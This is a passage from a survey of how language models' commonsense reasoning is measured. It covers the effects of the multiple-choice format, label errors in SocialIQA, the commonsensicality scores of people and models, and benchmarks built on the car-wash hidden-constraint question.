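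The scores depend heavily on how a program decides that two answers mean the same thing. The figures above come from matching synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database. This method almost never gave credit wrongly, but it missed 42% of the matches that human markers found. Boratko and colleagues also tried a neural network, RoBERTa, which missed 34% but was wrong about nearly a quarter of the matches it made. Switching from WordNet to RoBERTa raised the top-answer score of a system that searched Reddit for answers from 3.4% to 49.1%, while the score for people rose only from 78.4% to 81.2%. The gap between them shrank from 75 points to 32, although the answers were the same.

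### What happens when testers take the options away

Researchers can create generative tests by removing the answer options from existing multiple-choice tests. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024) did this for several tests, including CommonsenseQA, and models scored lower on the open versions. The most detailed recent studies of the multiple-choice format use exam questions and reading passages, so they are evidence of its general effects but only indirect evidence of its effect on commonsense tests.

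Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model they tested scored only 60%. Several models tuned for chat moved up the rankings, while a few openly available models with strong multiple-choice scores dropped a long way. These models are now old, but the results show that models can score near the top of a test with options and still have plenty of room to improve without them.

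Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, like "Which of these is most likely?" Others have several good answers. After Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, less than half of the originals remained, and science and engineering made up a larger share than before.

In the same study, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. It scored 87% on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a version that other researchers had cleaned to remove such clues. So even after the cleaning, the right endings differed from the wrong ones in ways a model could learn, and that was enough to get most answers right. The result doesn't show that models taking the test normally use these differences.

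Answer options can also hide mistakes in the test. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared models that chose a numerical answer with models that had to compute it. An audit found faults in 19 of the 67 question templates. Removing these faults raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points when models computed the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from options. A model that sees the options can often pick the one marked correct even when that option is wrong, perhaps because it is the closest to the model's own result, while a model that computes the true answer without seeing the options cannot do this.

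#### Credit for ruling answers out

Answer options help a model partly because it can eliminate the bad ones. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much this helps without making the model write anything. It pools the options from several questions about the same passage and asks the model to match each question with its answer, so five questions with four options each share one list of 20. A model that knows the answers should do as well as before, but one that relied on rejecting three weak options now also faces answers written for the other questions, many of which are plausible. The chance of guessing all five answers correctly falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2 million.

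All the models did worse with pooled options. On the reading test QuALITY, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost 3 points, and the weakest lost 24. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated passages, the models did at least as well as on the ordinary test, so the longer list and unfamiliar format did not cause the drop. The researchers had turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning, and models that reason through the list might lose less.

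This suggests that the elimination problem matters most for weaker models, and that strong models mostly recognise the right answer. But pooled options still include the right answer, and recognising it is easier than producing it.

Eltahir and colleagues tested whether models notice when no answer fits by deleting the correct answers to two of every five questions and telling the models that they could reply "none". Seven of the eight openly available models still chose an answer to at least 87% of the altered questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 17%. Adding "none of these" as a listed option to the ordinary multiple-choice questions made all the models better at recognizing when no answer fit, but it also made ten of the eleven more likely to reject questions that did have an answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) also reports that a "none of the above" option lowers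 models' scores even when they have the knowledge to answer. Ordinary multiple-choice tests seem to hardly measure whether a model can decide that no listed answer is good enough.

These findings affect how to read scores on newer tests of common sense. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a multiple-choice score of 81.9% for Claude Fable, close to the human score of 83.7%. A later leaderboard summary by Tabbit lists Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. Each question has six options, which may reveal the trick in a trick question, for example by including an answer that makes sense only to someone who has noticed it. The scores therefore do not measure how often a model would catch the trick without seeing the options. Removing the options might not lower scores by the 20% or so found for GPQA-Diamond, because its questions test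 very different knowledge.

### Can models produce what they cannot judge?

West and colleagues argue almost the opposite of what these option-removal studies suggest. They say that people usually understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it, but that language models learn to produce text directly and may give good answers without being able to recognise them as good.

One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, HellaSwag and a pair of abductive reasoning tasks. In one version, the model wrote an answer and three crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model chose an answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and on 7, both models did.

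West and colleagues also questioned the models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, and then one of them sketches a two-storey design. Asked whether the first sketch showed two storeys, GPT-4 said yes, although the story doesn't include that detail. It also concluded that the friends put in the plumbing after the walls, although plumbing usually goes inside them. GPT-4 had written a fluent story but failed at implicit inferences about it. These examples were chosen by hand, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

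The claim is consistent with Chandak and colleagues' results. Chandak and colleagues found that models score lower without options than with them, while West and colleagues found that models compare better with people when they write than when they choose. The kind of question matters too. A physics question typically has one right answer, which is hard to come up with, but the question of why Austin went to a bar after a bad day at work has many acceptable answers, and a model can give the safest one.

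There are also reasons to doubt that the tests measured understanding. The score for writing counts any acceptable answer, but the score for choosing counts only the gold label, so a model loses the point if it picks a different but reasonable option. In the SocialIQA item about Sydney, for example, one of the descriptions marked wrong is also true of her. The comparison of written answers may be unfair to people as well, because the human answers were the datasets' reference answers, which are often short phrases in multiple-choice tests. In one example that crowd workers saw, the human explanation of why Austin had a drink was "Settle down", next to a full paragraph about stress and relaxation. Someone asked to answer the question properly would surely have written more. Workers often said that they preferred GPT-4's answers because they were longer and better written.

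The experiments with harder wrong answers are better evidence for the paradox. On a task of choosing the right summary of an article, GPT-4 scored 100% when the wrong summaries were about something else, but 19% when they contained subtle errors. People were consistently accurate. If a model can write a good summary and still choose one with a false detail, it can produce text that it cannot reliably check. But this was a summarising task, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of whether current models can judge everyday inferences.

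### The cost of marking free answers

A score for free answers is only as reliable as the method used to mark them. The easiest method is to count overlapping words. BLEU, for example, measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with the reference answers. In the abductive writing test, people's explanations had a BLEU score of only 8.25 out of 100, although judges accepted 96% of them. Two people can explain the same event equally well without sharing a phrase. One version of GPT-2 also scored slightly higher on BLEU than another (2.29 against 2.23), although judges accepted fewer of its explanations (38% against 42%).

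Human judges can recognise an unexpected answer as a good one, but they are slow and expensive. The graders in Chandak and colleagues' study spent more than a minute on each response, even though they only had to compare it with a known answer.

Language models judge answers much faster than people do, but they tend to be too lenient. When frontier models of the time judged answers without a reference answer, over 80% of their errors came from accepting answers that people had marked wrong. A test marked this way would therefore tend to give models scores that are too high.

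A model judges responses much more accurately when it is given the right answer and asked only whether the response matches it. Chandak and colleagues tested this on maths questions, where a program could check the marking. DeepSeek v3's agreement with the program was 0.72 without the right answer and 0.98 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the science and general exam questions, good models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the judge, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

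Grading against a reference answer works best when a question has a single right answer, which everyday questions often lack. If the reference answer to where people keep a spare pillow case is "drawer", a strict judge would reject "linen cupboard", which is at least as good. Testers can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, but mistakes in the rubric will lead to wrong marks. Another option is to keep ProtoQA's hundred human answers to each question but use a modern language model instead of WordNet to match a system's answers to them. That would give credit for common answers, but a sensible answer that none of the hundred people thought of would still score nothing.

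## Do people agree on the right answers?

A benchmark counts an answer as right when it matches the gold label, but a sensible answer can fail to match for two reasons. The label may be mistaken, so that almost anyone who read the question carefully would choose another option, or careful readers may disagree about the answer. Testers can correct a mistaken label, but when careful readers disagree, any single label will cause some reasonable answers to be counted as wrong.

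Asking several people to rate how plausible each option is helps to tell these cases apart. In an invented example, people rate what to do with month-old milk on a scale from 1 to 5, giving "throw it away" 4.6, "smell it first" 4.5 and "drink it" 1.4. If the gold label is "drink it", the label is probably mistaken, because the raters agree that this option is implausible. If the gold label is "smell it first", it is defensible, but so is "throw it away".

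### Mistaken labels and badly written questions

Palta and colleagues (2024) collected plausibility ratings for 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. According to *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025), more than 22% of these questions were problematic, though with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 27%. The problem was typically that the option people rated most plausible was not the gold label, and many of these questions were ambiguous or had options that did not fit them. Some of these mismatches were probably closer to differences of opinion than to mistakes, since people disagreed more often about the best answer when the top two options had similar ratings.

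One CommonsenseQA question asks about someone crossing a river with wet feet and a dry body, and its gold label is "valley". That label is right only for readers who guess the question writer's reasoning. The writer probably ruled out a bridge, where your feet would stay dry, and a waterfall, where all of you would get wet. But wet feet and a dry body show only that the water is shallow, and rivers can be shallow outside valleys too. A person standing on a bridge may also be in a valley.

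Mousavi and colleagues checked every question in SocialIQA's development set, which testers use because the answers to the final test set are private. Two researchers, supervised by a senior researcher, reviewed the 1,954 questions, judged 576 (29.5%) to be faulty and kept the other 1,378. Of the faulty questions, 361 had faults of meaning, such as attributing an action to the wrong person or being so vague that several answers were equally good. The item about Sydney and the homeless woman has this kind of fault, because two of the descriptions are true. Another 130 questions had answers that made little social sense, and 85 had duplicated text, repeated options or broken grammar.

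Mousavi and colleagues then compared five models' scores on all the questions with their scores on the sound ones. The last column below is calculated from the other two. The published scores are rounded, so the calculated values could be off by about three points either way.

| Model | All 1,954 questions | The 1,378 sound questions | The 576 faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | about 39% |
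| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | about 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | about 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | about 59% |
| o1 (preview version) | 80% | 92% | about 51% |

GPT-4 scored one point higher than o1 on the full set, but o1 scored two points higher on the sound questions. GPT-4 led on the full set only because it matched more of the labels on faulty questions. Faulty questions made up less than a third of the test but accounted for about 70% of o1's errors.

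Mousavi and colleagues say that o1's 92% surpasses human accuracy, but the human score they compare it with, 87%, is for all 1,954 questions. People would probably score higher on the sound ones too. The audit may also slightly inflate the models' scores. It used odd or inconsistent model answers as clues to where the faults were, and reviewers who look hardest at the questions that models miss will tend to remove those questions. Many of the faulty questions must still suggest the answer that their writers intended. Even if people answered every sound question correctly, an overall score of 87% means that they matched the gold label on at least about 55% of the faulty ones, where guessing would give 33%.

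For CommonsenseQA, the evidence about the whole test is weaker. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to sort test items into those that were fine, those with an unclear question and those with unclear options. The model flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA and only 2.8% of MMLU, a collection of academic exam questions. The flagged items are candidates for people to check, not confirmed faults. The same project also used a different automatic method to look for suspect questions, and human reviewers attributed 21 of 30 flags to problems with that method, keeping only 9 as possible faults in the benchmarks. CommonsenseQA may also look less clear than it is, because its question writers deliberately used closely related options.

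### How much do labels vary from person to person?

Most benchmarks publish one label for each question, so outsiders cannot see how far the labellers agreed. For *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (2024), Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues therefore collected new labels from several people for each question in two tests, TG-CSR and ComVE. A small group labelled TG-CSR under laboratory conditions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled 2,000 sentences from ComVE, such as "He drinks milk", as plausible or implausible. The audit did not include CommonsenseQA or SocialIQA.

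Kejriwal and colleagues borrowed their measures from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about noise, the book's term for unwanted variation in human judgement. Level noise is the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. If one annotator calls 60 of 100 sentences plausible and another calls 40 plausible, their averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the level noise is 0.1. Level noise can miss disagreement about individual sentences. If two annotators each call 50 sentences plausible, the level noise is zero, even if they chose opposite halves.

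Pattern noise is meant to capture disagreement about particular sentences. The simplest formula averages the labels for each sentence and takes the standard deviation of those averages. But if everyone agrees that 60 of the 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, this gives 0.49 instead of zero. Kejriwal and colleagues replaced it with the standard deviation of the labels for each sentence, followed by the standard deviation of those numbers. This correctly gives zero when everyone agrees, but it also gives zero when every sentence splits the annotators evenly, because all the sentences then have the same standard deviation. The formula measures how much disagreement varies from sentence to sentence.

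Kejriwal and colleagues found that label noise changed estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. Many published differences between models are smaller than that. They also question how researchers interpret human baselines. People score at most about 90% on SocialIQA, but its gold labels also came from people, so it is doubtful that a typical person is wrong about the other 10%. Kejriwal and colleagues prefer to say that human judgement varies on those questions.

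### Measuring common sense without gold labels

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used no gold labels. In their view, someone has common sense to the extent that they share their community's beliefs and know what the community believes. They measured this with ratings that Whiting and Watts had collected in 2022 for an earlier study, in which 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk each rated 50 random statements from a set of 4,407 short ones. About 23 people rated each statement, saying whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The majority opinion was "agree" if at least half of the raters agreed.

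Each person then gets three scores:

- Consensus is the share of statements on which the person's own opinion matches the majority opinion.
- Awareness is the share of statements on which the person correctly predicts the majority opinion.
- Commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two, √(consensus × awareness).

Someone with a consensus of 0.81 and an awareness of 0.64 has a commonsensicality of √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. This is almost the same as the ordinary average, 0.725, but the two kinds of average differ more when the scores are further apart. A person who always shared the majority opinion but predicted it only a quarter of the time would get √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, while the ordinary average would be 0.625, so a high score on one measure cannot fully make up for a low score on the other.

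One of the statements was "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Of the 21 people who rated it, 12 agreed. The model Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost a point for consensus and gained one for awareness.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions about all 4,407 statements and told them to begin each answer with "yes" or "no". The more probable word counted as the model's answer. To compare a model with a person, they scored the model only on the 50 statements that the person had rated. They repeated this for every person and counted how often the model did better. By this count, 25 of the 35 models were below the human median. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus did better than about a third.

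| | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Median person | | | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The median person scored 79.4%, disagreeing with the majority on about a fifth of the statements. Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 model with 11 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4 and better than GPT-5. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size went with an average gain of 8.6 points, but models that users preferred in side-by-side comparisons did not score significantly higher.

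GPT-5's separate scores may explain part of this. It ranked 11th of the 35 models for awareness but only 25th for consensus, so compared with the other models, it was much better at predicting what people believe than at agreeing with them. It is debatable whether this shows a lack of common sense, because a model that rejects a popular misconception loses points for consensus even if it accurately predicts how many people believe it.

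#### Do models and people agree about the same statements?

Nguyen and colleagues also scored the statements themselves, to see which ones count as common sense. Consensus measures how close people are to unanimous. If d is the share of people who agree with a statement, consensus is 2 × |d − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority opinion, and commonsensicality is again the geometric mean of the two. For example, 19 of 22 people (86%) agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 (95%) thought that most others would agree. This gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83.

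To get the same scores from a model, Nguyen and colleagues treated its probabilities as the opinions of an imaginary population. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 95%, then 95% of this population agrees. GPT-3.5's population agreed almost unanimously with the statement about experience, but only 40% expected others to agree, so the statement's commonsensicality was √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60.

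Across all the statements, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13. When Nguyen and colleagues split the people at random into two halves and compared their scores, the correlation was 0.60. This is lower than one might expect, partly because people disagree about what is common sense and partly because each half had only about a dozen raters per statement.

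The gap between 0.43 and 0.60 probably understates the models' shortfall, because the models were compared with the full sample, whose scores are more reliable than those of half the sample. The standard formula for doubling a sample puts the full sample's reliability at 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75. A model that perfectly predicted the true level of agreement for every statement would then correlate with the human scores at about √0.75, or 0.87. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes a simpler kind of score.

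However, a regression that combined all 35 models predicted 36% of the variation in the human scores (a correlation of about 0.6), while the best single model predicted 17%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that instruction training partly explains the poor individual results, because it pushes a model towards one favoured answer. Many models gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% even when people were divided.

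### How fair is the comparison?

Five features of the study make the comparison between models and people less certain than the headline numbers.

All but one of the 35 models came out by mid-2024. The exception is GPT-5, from August 2025, which was prompted not to include any reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Newer models would not necessarily do better, since GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-3.5 (75.2% against 76.8%).

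The models and the people both had to answer yes or no. GPT-4o sometimes disagreed with the statement "People open a window when they feel hot" because some people use fans or air conditioning instead. It clearly had the relevant knowledge, but it treated an ordinary generalisation, which allows exceptions, as a claim about everyone. Most people probably read such sentences less literally. Nguyen and colleagues registered their prompts before collecting the data and say they wanted to test the models in their default mode. They also let GPT-4o explain itself before answering, but they did not score the models this way and published only examples, in which its answer often changed between attempts.

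The prompt can substantially change a model's score. To check whether models were trying to please the user, Nguyen and colleagues told three of them that they were independent participants in an academic survey and should not try to guess what the researchers wanted to hear. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.2%, below the human median, to 81.3%, above it. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 rose from 80.6% to 82.1%, but GPT-3.5 fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. The count of 25 models below the median therefore depends on the prompt used.

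The scoring favors people because each person's own vote helped decide the majority opinion that Nguyen and colleagues scored them against, while the models had no vote. With about 23 raters for each statement, one vote can settle a close case. To account for this, Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results with each model's vote included. The models' scores rose by one to two points, and their ranking hardly changed. If the human median stays at 79.4%, only one more model, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, scores above it.

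That reply does not address people's larger advantage, which is that they are being compared with people like themselves. Nguyen and colleagues would say that this is the purpose of the measure, because they define common sense as whatever a community shares. But then a low score shows that a model differs from this group, not that it reasons badly.

**Many of the statements are not obvious examples of common sense.** The collection includes 709 aphorisms from books and 668 statements from American campaign emails, as well as statements from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Participants classed 2,805 of the 4,407 statements as opinions, including "Philosophy is properly home sickness the wish to be everywhere at home" and a claim that a particular politician will be an effective leader. Some ATOMIC statements are as faulty as the questions in the audits. For example, "If max accidentally shot then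 max wants to call the ambulance" does not make clear whether Max fired the gun or was hit.

The individual scores also give every statement the same weight. Agreeing that success is mostly a matter of showing up counts as much as agreeing with a statement nobody disputes. Yet people split 12 to 9 on whether success is mostly showing up, and the majority would have reversed if two of them had answered differently. If commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone is expected to know, a statement that divides people this closely hardly belongs in a test of it.

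Nguyen and colleagues accept that their statements probably do not represent common sense as a whole, but say that other researchers can apply the method to any collection of statements. They also compared facts with opinions, and found that people agreed more about facts, by 9.4 points of commonsensicality. Most models also scored higher on facts. Mixtral-8x22B rose from 82.3% to 86.2%, and GPT-5 from 75.7% to 77.8%. These scores do not show whether the models would catch up with people on facts alone. The table of results by type of statement lists a "human median", but its overall value of 70.1% matches the median for statements, not the 79.4% for people.

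**All the raters came from one pool.** Nearly everyone lived in the United States, 80.5% were white, and about 62% had at least a four-year college degree. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one, which matters for statements from campaign emails. Nguyen and colleagues say that "humans" in their paper means this group, and that they do not know how GPT-4o would rank among, for example, American college students. The data therefore cannot show how far people in other countries would accept what these raters took for granted.

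These points weaken the claim that most models have less common sense than the typical person, because a change of prompt can move a model across the human median and the models tested are out of date. The finding that people differ is more secure because it does not depend on the models, though the raters' backgrounds and the choice of statements still affect how large the differences are.

### Human baselines and scores near 100%

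When people score 87% on a test, they lose some points to careless slips and others to doubtful labels, and only the slips are errors in the ordinary sense. A model with the same score may fail on quite different questions, including some that no person would get wrong. Publishing the full range of individual human scores, as Nguyen and colleagues do, lets readers see how many people a model outperforms.

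Combining several people's answers, as the human baselines for CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA did, removes most careless mistakes but doesn't correct for wrong labels. If a question's gold label is wrong and most people choose the sensible answer, their combined answer is marked incorrect.

Faulty questions also limit how high a sensible model can score. A model that answered all 1,378 sound SocialIQA questions correctly and matched the labels on half of the 576 faulty ones, roughly o1's rate on those, would score (1,378 + 288) / 1,954 = 85%. With GPT-4's success rate on the faulty questions, it would score 88%. To reach 95%, it would have to match the labels on 83% of them. Some of the faults are only grammatical slips, so a good model might do better than o1 on those questions. But where the label itself is doubtful, a model is most likely to match it by learning the test writers' habits or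 by having seen the answers, so the last few points on such a test are poor evidence of better common sense.

Removing every disputed question would make the labels more reliable, but it would also remove cases where common sense includes knowing that people differ. Someone hosting a dinner should realise that some guests will use milk that others would throw away. Test designers can keep such questions if they record how many people choose each answer, as in ProtoQA, and ask the model what people would say. If 55 of 100 people would throw the milk away and 40 would smell it first, a model that predicts a fairly even split should get more credit than one that is certain of either answer.

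## Do models notice what a question leaves unsaid?

In February 2026, a question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The question doesn't state this, and the short distance suggests walking. A reader has to infer that the car is probably at home with its owner and that walking would leave it there. The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides which answer is right.

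*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon. Its author tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reports a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 42 of the 53 chose "walk". When Opper asked each model ten times, five chose "drive" every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), and 33 never did.

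Opper also had 10,000 people choose between the two answers, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better. Many of the people probably answered carelessly, since they had two buttons and little time, but not everyone gets such questions right.

Some models gave the right answer for the wrong reason. On the single try, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten-run test, it made the same argument each time but chose "walk".

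### What happens when the constraint goes away

A right answer to the car-wash question is weak evidence of reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model that tends to recommend driving will also get it right. To tell reasoning from this tendency, a tester can remove the constraint that the car must be at the car wash. If the person only wants to buy a gift card there, walking makes sense. A model that took the constraint into account should switch to "walk", while one that favours driving will not.

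Li and colleagues began with seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect. They put the question to each model, added the word "Final:", and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Their score is

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

so a positive score favours walking. A score of 4.9, for example, means that the model considers "walk" about 134 times as probable as "drive".

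They asked about the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same question about going for coffee, where the sensible answer depends on distance. The two curves had nearly the same shape in all seven models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. If the hidden constraint had governed the decision, the car-wash score would have stayed below zero at every distance and hardly changed. The constraint only lowered the car-wash curve, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model.

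| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B still preferred walking when the car wash was a kilometre away. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer driving at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it was right because it had only a weak preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to make it choose driving.

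A sloping curve does not by itself show poor reasoning. A person who fully understands the constraint might also be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 50 metres, because the longer distance gives them a second reason to drive. But other results support Li and colleagues' interpretation. When the question was about getting a new tyre fitted, which also requires the car, GPT-OSS-120B slightly preferred walking at 10 metres. In Opper's test, the model chose "drive" in only 1 of 10 runs.

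The models in this experiment had to answer without writing any steps, so the curves show an initial tendency that a reasoning model might correct before answering. The constraint also had more effect on the answers with some other cues. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, five of the six models they tested rejected that shop at every price.

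### Which constraints do models miss?

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday questions. In 142 of them, a tempting cue such as closeness, speed or price conflicts with a hidden constraint. They asked 14 models each question ten times, and Qwen3-32B marked the answers. Its marks agreed with those of two human markers about 90% of the time.

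The models averaged 84.2% on the 142 questions, with scores ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Scores also differed widely between kinds of constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed at that time | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
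| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence questions were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0% and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 29.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%.

Li and colleagues also wrote three versions of 19 scenarios, with a strong, medium or weak cue. In one scenario, for example, the car wash might be 50 metres away (strong), ten minutes away on foot (medium) or two miles away (weak). Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue, which fits the tendency of models to favour the answer that is usually right.

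HOB also includes rewritten questions without the constraint. Average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%, which suggests that some models were choosing the cautious option by default. But the rewrites changed too many other details to confirm this. In one, getting the car washed before a road trip became picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs of original and rewritten questions, and only 4 matched closely enough to meet the standard the team later set.

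### Matched pairs and selectivity

CORE-100, Li and colleagues' second benchmark, consists of 100 pairs of closely matched questions. In one pair, a single word changes from "couch" to "lamp". A couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp is not, so the sensible choice changes too. The questions in a pair never differ in length by more than two words.

Li and colleagues drafted 141 such scenarios with the help of a language model. Five trained raters answered each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the answer and removing the constraint reversed it. Li and colleagues fixed these rules before testing any model, so they did not choose questions because models failed them. Each of ten models then answered every version seven times, choosing between two options.

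In each scenario, one option respects the constraint, such as driving to the car wash. Let pA be the share of answers that choose this option when the constraint is present ("active"), and pR the share that choose it when the constraint is absent ("removed"). Selectivity measures how far the model's choice changes between the two versions:

S = pA − pR.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the two versions. Since choosing the constrained option is wrong when the constraint is absent, the accuracy there is 1 − pR, and the average is

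½ (pA + 1 − pR) = (1 + S) / 2.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained option in 100% of answers when the constraint was present and in 18% when it was absent. Its selectivity, the difference between these rates, was 0.82, and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. The raters chose the constrained option 96% and 10% of the time, for a selectivity of 0.87 (calculated from unrounded rates) and a balanced accuracy of 0.93. The model scored four points higher than the raters on the questions with the constraint, but its balanced accuracy across both versions was about two points lower.

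| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 85.7% |
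| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 70.5% |

Accuracy on constraint-present questions alone flatters a cautious model. A model that always chose the constrained option would score 100% on them, although its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%, no better than tossing a coin. In general, subtracting balanced accuracy from constraint-present accuracy gives

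pA − (1 + S) / 2 = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)].

Here pR is how often the model applies a constraint that is absent, and 1 − pA is how often it misses one that is present. For GPT-5.4 these error rates are 0.31 and 0.08, so its constraint-present score is about 11 points higher than its balanced accuracy. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so their constraint-present scores were all too high, by between 4 and 11 points. Ranking the models by balanced accuracy instead moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second.

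Li and colleagues conclude that nine of the ten models are less selective than people. This is uncertain for the strongest of the nine, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, because their 95% confidence intervals all include the human raters' selectivity. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout were clearly less selective. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the raters, whose own answers decided which scenarios stayed in the benchmark.

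Selectivity weights both kinds of error equally, although they seldom matter equally to a user. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to the car wash without the car has to go back for it. A user might reasonably prefer a model that errs on the side of driving, but a test of whether the model takes the constraint into account still has to include both versions of the question.

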